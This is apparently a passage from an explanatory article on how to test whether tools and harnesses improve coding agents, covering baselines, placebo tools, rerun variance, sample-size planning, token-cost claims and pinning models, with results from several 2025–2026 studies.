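The gain is largest, at 10 points, for the model with 4 billion parameters. The smallest model scores close to the minimum, and a builder who tested only on it would have underestimated the tools. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gains less than 3 points, which narrowly failed the test Bellam had set in advance. It still fails about 70 per cent of the tasks, so a ceiling effect does not explain its small gain.

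A further experiment explains the small gain. Bellam placed the right functions among the results of a scripted first search and measured how often each model used them. The 4-billion-parameter model used them about three fifths as often as the 32-billion one, and the 1.7-billion model about a fifth as often. The tools helped the 32-billion model little because it usually found the code without them.

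Part of the small models' gain came from better formatting rather than from finding code. The 4-billion-parameter model gave at least one properly written function name in 44 per cent of its runs without the tools and 83 per cent with them, because the tools print names that the model can copy. Among runs with a usable answer, the gains for most of the Qwen3 models shrank to between 1 and 3 points. Builders who test on a weak model should therefore check whether their tool improves the model's reasoning or only its formatting, which a simpler program could fix.

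Other studies mostly agree that stronger models gain less from a harness. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI agents wrote harnesses for two models, and the weaker one, GPT-5.4 mini, improved on every benchmark. The stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash improved almost only on the benchmark where it had much to gain, and did worse on tasks it already handled well. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of machine-learning engineering, reports that a plain coding agent with a stronger model tends to close the lead that a specialised harness had with a weaker one.

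*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes an agent that writes its own tools while it works. On a sample of 50 repair tasks, the agent's advantage over a plain agent grew with the strength of the model, and a weak model did worse with it than without. Writing a useful tool takes skill that a weak model lacks. Builders can't assume they know how a tool's benefit will change with model strength, so they need to test it with at least two models.

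### What "without the tool" should mean

How much a tool appears to help also depends on the baseline. Bi and colleagues compared five published agents with three simple harnesses at finding the causes of failures in cloud applications. One harness sent the model a single request with a selection of the data, one let the model query the data, and one was the coding agent Codex. The comparison used three models, but Codex ran on only two. The simple harnesses ranked the true cause first in 65 to 77 per cent of the 90 cases, compared with 16 to 53 per cent for the published agents.

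Statistical methods that use no language model scored 6 to 39 per cent. Three of the five published agents beat all of these methods but scored lower than the same model in a plain harness. One of the three, RCA-Agent, scored 32 per cent on GPT-6 Luna and 63 per cent on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A team that upgraded from Luna to DeepSeek could have reported that its agent's accuracy had nearly doubled, but a single request to the same DeepSeek model scored 76 per cent.

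Bi and colleagues traced one case to show how a hand-written procedure can lead to a wrong diagnosis. A service had stopped accepting connections, and the log of the service calling it contained hundreds of lines about refused connections. All three simple harnesses found those lines. FoA, a published agent, chose a general procedure that never reads logs and blamed the wrong service.

The gap may make the published agents look worse than they are. Three of the five had no released code, so Bi and colleagues rebuilt them from the papers. They also withheld the type of fault because it would give away the answer, but FoA's designers had assumed that an alert would supply it and used it to choose the procedure. All the models date from 2026, and the procedures may have helped the weaker models they were written for. For a builder choosing a design today, though, the simple harness did better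 on every model tested with both kinds of agent.

A good baseline also gets the same resources as the tool. If a tool makes eight attempts and keeps the best, the plain model should get eight attempts and the same checker. Bellam built a placebo of fake tools that returned random code from the same project. The fake tools had the same names, output format and number of allowed actions as the real ones. They neither helped nor hurt most models, but they made two small models less accurate. The real tools beat the fake ones for eight of the nine models, which is good evidence that the information they returned helped, not just the extra options. The builder of a bug finder could run a similar test by giving the model the analysis of an unrelated function.

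### Reruns and the smallest difference a test can show

Even a fair baseline is of little use if the difference from it is smaller than the variation between runs. Liu and Han measured this variation by counting flips, which are tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun with nothing changed flipped a median of 13 per cent of outcomes, or about six tasks. Changing the harness also flipped 13 per cent, while changing the model flipped 26 per cent.

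If one harness were really better at certain tasks, it should win the same tasks again on a second run. Liu and Han checked this with the two small Qwen models. In 12 cases, two harnesses got different results on the same task in both runs. The same harness won both times in 5 of these cases and the winner changed in 7, which is about what chance would produce.

Some harness effects were real, but their direction depended on the model. On the 447 easier tasks, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the two other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it doesn't prompt a model to continue when a response hits the length limit. That ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent. A builder who had tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

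Forty-five tasks are too few for most comparisons of this kind. When two versions of a tool run on the same tasks, only the tasks on which they disagree can show which is better. If they disagree on six and the new version wins all six, the chance of a result this one-sided by luck is 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3 per cent, just under the usual 5 per cent threshold. With five disagreements the chance is 6 per cent, so winning all five is not enough. Liu and Han calculate that a test on 45 tasks detects a difference of 13 points only half the time, and that it cannot reliably detect a difference of any size. With 447 tasks, a test detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

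A standard approximation lets a builder plan the number of tasks in advance:

n ≈ 7.8 × d / g²

Here g is the gain the builder wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting, and d is the share of tasks on which the two versions disagree. In the invented example, if the versions disagree on 30 per cent of tasks for the small model, about 60 tasks are enough to detect the 20-point gain. If they disagree on 7 per cent for the frontier model, detecting the 2-point gain takes about 1,400 tasks, almost three times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. The formula slightly underestimates the number of tasks needed. For a 5.2-point gain and 14 per cent disagreement, it gives about 400, while Liu and Han's exact calculation gives 447.

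Running both versions several times and averaging the results reduces the noise. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 447 easier tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that a team with only that run would have reported as a harness effect. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

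Single runs are even riskier with a weak model such as Luna, whose scores varied widely between passes in the tests by Bi and colleagues. On Luna, Codex averaged 68.9 per cent and the query agent averaged 68.5 per cent, practically a tie. Comparing one pass of each could have put Codex 10 points ahead or 9 points behind, depending on the passes.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested three harnesses with two models on 50 command-line tasks, running each combination once. With the same model, pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 percentage points, or at most four tasks. By Liu and Han's calculation, a test of this size can't distinguish even the largest of these differences from chance.

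### When the gain is in cost

Vats and Golev found a much larger difference in tokens, with the OpenCode harness using about 40 times as many per solved task as Goose. The true ratio is probably smaller, because the two harnesses may count tokens differently. Goose's total works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low for an agent that rereads its instructions and history each turn. Builders who claim a saving should take token counts from the model's provider, not the harness.

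SALT, a tool that adds type annotations to Python code, has a better-supported claim. A type annotation states what kind of value, such as text or a whole number, a function accepts or returns. SALT works out some types by static analysis. It then asks the model about the functions whose types would settle the most others, and includes short notes on what the analysis found. Oh, Pradel and Oh (2026), in *Prompt Less, Infer More*, built SALT on Aider, an open-source coding assistant, and tested the same models with SALT and with Aider alone.

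| Model | Correct, Aider alone | Correct, SALT | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 72.03% | 76.76% | 17% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 82.41% | 84.06% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 84.13% | 85.82% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.71% | 93.09% | 5% |

The last row comes from an easier test. Oh and colleagues removed every annotation for the other models, but to save money they removed the annotations from only 10 per cent of the files for GPT-5.5, so it could read the correct types in the rest of the project. Some of GPT-5.5's high starting score therefore comes from the easier test, and the shrinking gain doesn't clearly show that stronger models need SALT less.

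The gain on GPT-5.5 is 6 more correct annotations out of 1,606, from one run. SALT scored higher than Aider in six of the twelve projects, lower in four and the same in two, so these results don't support a claim about accuracy. The savings are far more convincing, because SALT cut the number of calls to GPT-5.5 from 640 to 448 and the cost from $73.42 to $18.49, and both fell in all twelve projects. The cost fell by more than the number of calls because the prompts were also much shorter. With gpt-oss and GLM-4.7, SALT saved 73 and 79 per cent.

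A builder in this position would like to say that the tool is as accurate and costs a quarter as much. The accuracy claim needs its own evidence, because a test that finds no difference may be too small to detect one. The usual method is to set an acceptable loss beforehand and then show that the plausible range of differences stays within it. Bellam used this method to test whether the 4-billion-parameter model with tools could replace the 32-billion-parameter model without them, allowing a loss of up to 5 points. Over 1,250 tasks the smaller model was 4.6 points behind, but the plausible loss extended to 6 points, so the test did not show that the loss was acceptable. The loss also depended on how Bellam worded the instructions. It was 7.4 points with the main prompt and only 0.4 with one paraphrase.

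### Which model to test on

A small open-weight model suits repeated testing because it costs little to run and the builder can pin it. Pinning means recording the exact weights, the number of bits per parameter, the software that runs the model and its settings, so that anyone can run the same model years later. If a new version of the tool then scores higher on the same tasks with the pinned model, the improvement must come from the tool or from chance.

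Researchers can rarely keep a model fixed between experiments when they use it through an API. DeepSeek retired DeepSeek-V4-Flash while Liu and Han were working on their study, and the old API name now leads to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A researcher who repeated the experiment using that name would test a different model, perhaps without noticing. Vats and Golev warn that a provider's default settings can also change between runs.

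*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences, 69 of which used OpenAI's services. Only five of the 69 were fit for a reproduction attempt, and none of the five attempts reproduced the original results. OpenAI had withdrawn some of the models, including code-davinci-002, which most of one study depended on. Pinning models alone would not have made the rest reproducible, since only 18 of the 69 papers had released their materials.

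Pinning a model doesn't make its output identical across runs either. Bellam ran one model twice on 485 tasks, always choosing the most probable token, and the results still differed on 27, so a pinned model also needs reruns.

The main weakness of a small test model is that it may score too low for the tool's effect to show, and it may fail for reasons unrelated to the tool. In more than half of Bellam's runs, both with and without the tools, Gemma 4 12B never submitted an answer, so the tools had little chance to help it. A frontier model avoids those low scores and shows whether the tool is still useful to customers who can afford the best model. But it may score so high without the tool that there is little room for improvement, and its maker may withdraw it within a year. One of the very large open-weight models would have most of the advantages of both, since it is near the frontier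 and nobody can withdraw the weights, but the builder would have to rent the hardware to run it.

The most complete published advice is *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, by Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), a group of 22 researchers who last revised it in June 2026. It requires researchers to report the exact model and version, the configuration and the date of the experiment. It also recommends, but does not require, that they:

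- repeat experiments and report the spread of the results;
- justify the number of repetitions, for example by calculating what difference the test could detect;
- compare the tool with a method that uses no language model;
- include an open-weight model as a baseline.

Baltes and colleagues concede that open models often lag behind the frontier, so improvements are harder to demonstrate on open models alone. They also cite a survey of 572 code benchmarks, 64 per cent of which reported a single run without controlling for randomness. The advice on baselines and repetition is optional, so a study can name its model, version and date as required but never run that model without the tool.

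The full design is inexpensive. A builder could run a pinned small model and a current frontier model on 250 tasks, twice with the tool and twice without, for a total of 2,000 runs. If two versions disagree on 14 per cent of tasks, 250 tasks are enough to detect a gain of about 7 points, and the second run makes somewhat smaller gains detectable. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40 cents per task on Liu and Han's hardest repairs, so the frontier half would cost about $400. When a stronger model appears, the builder has to repeat only that half, and the pinned model's scores remain comparable across versions of the tool.
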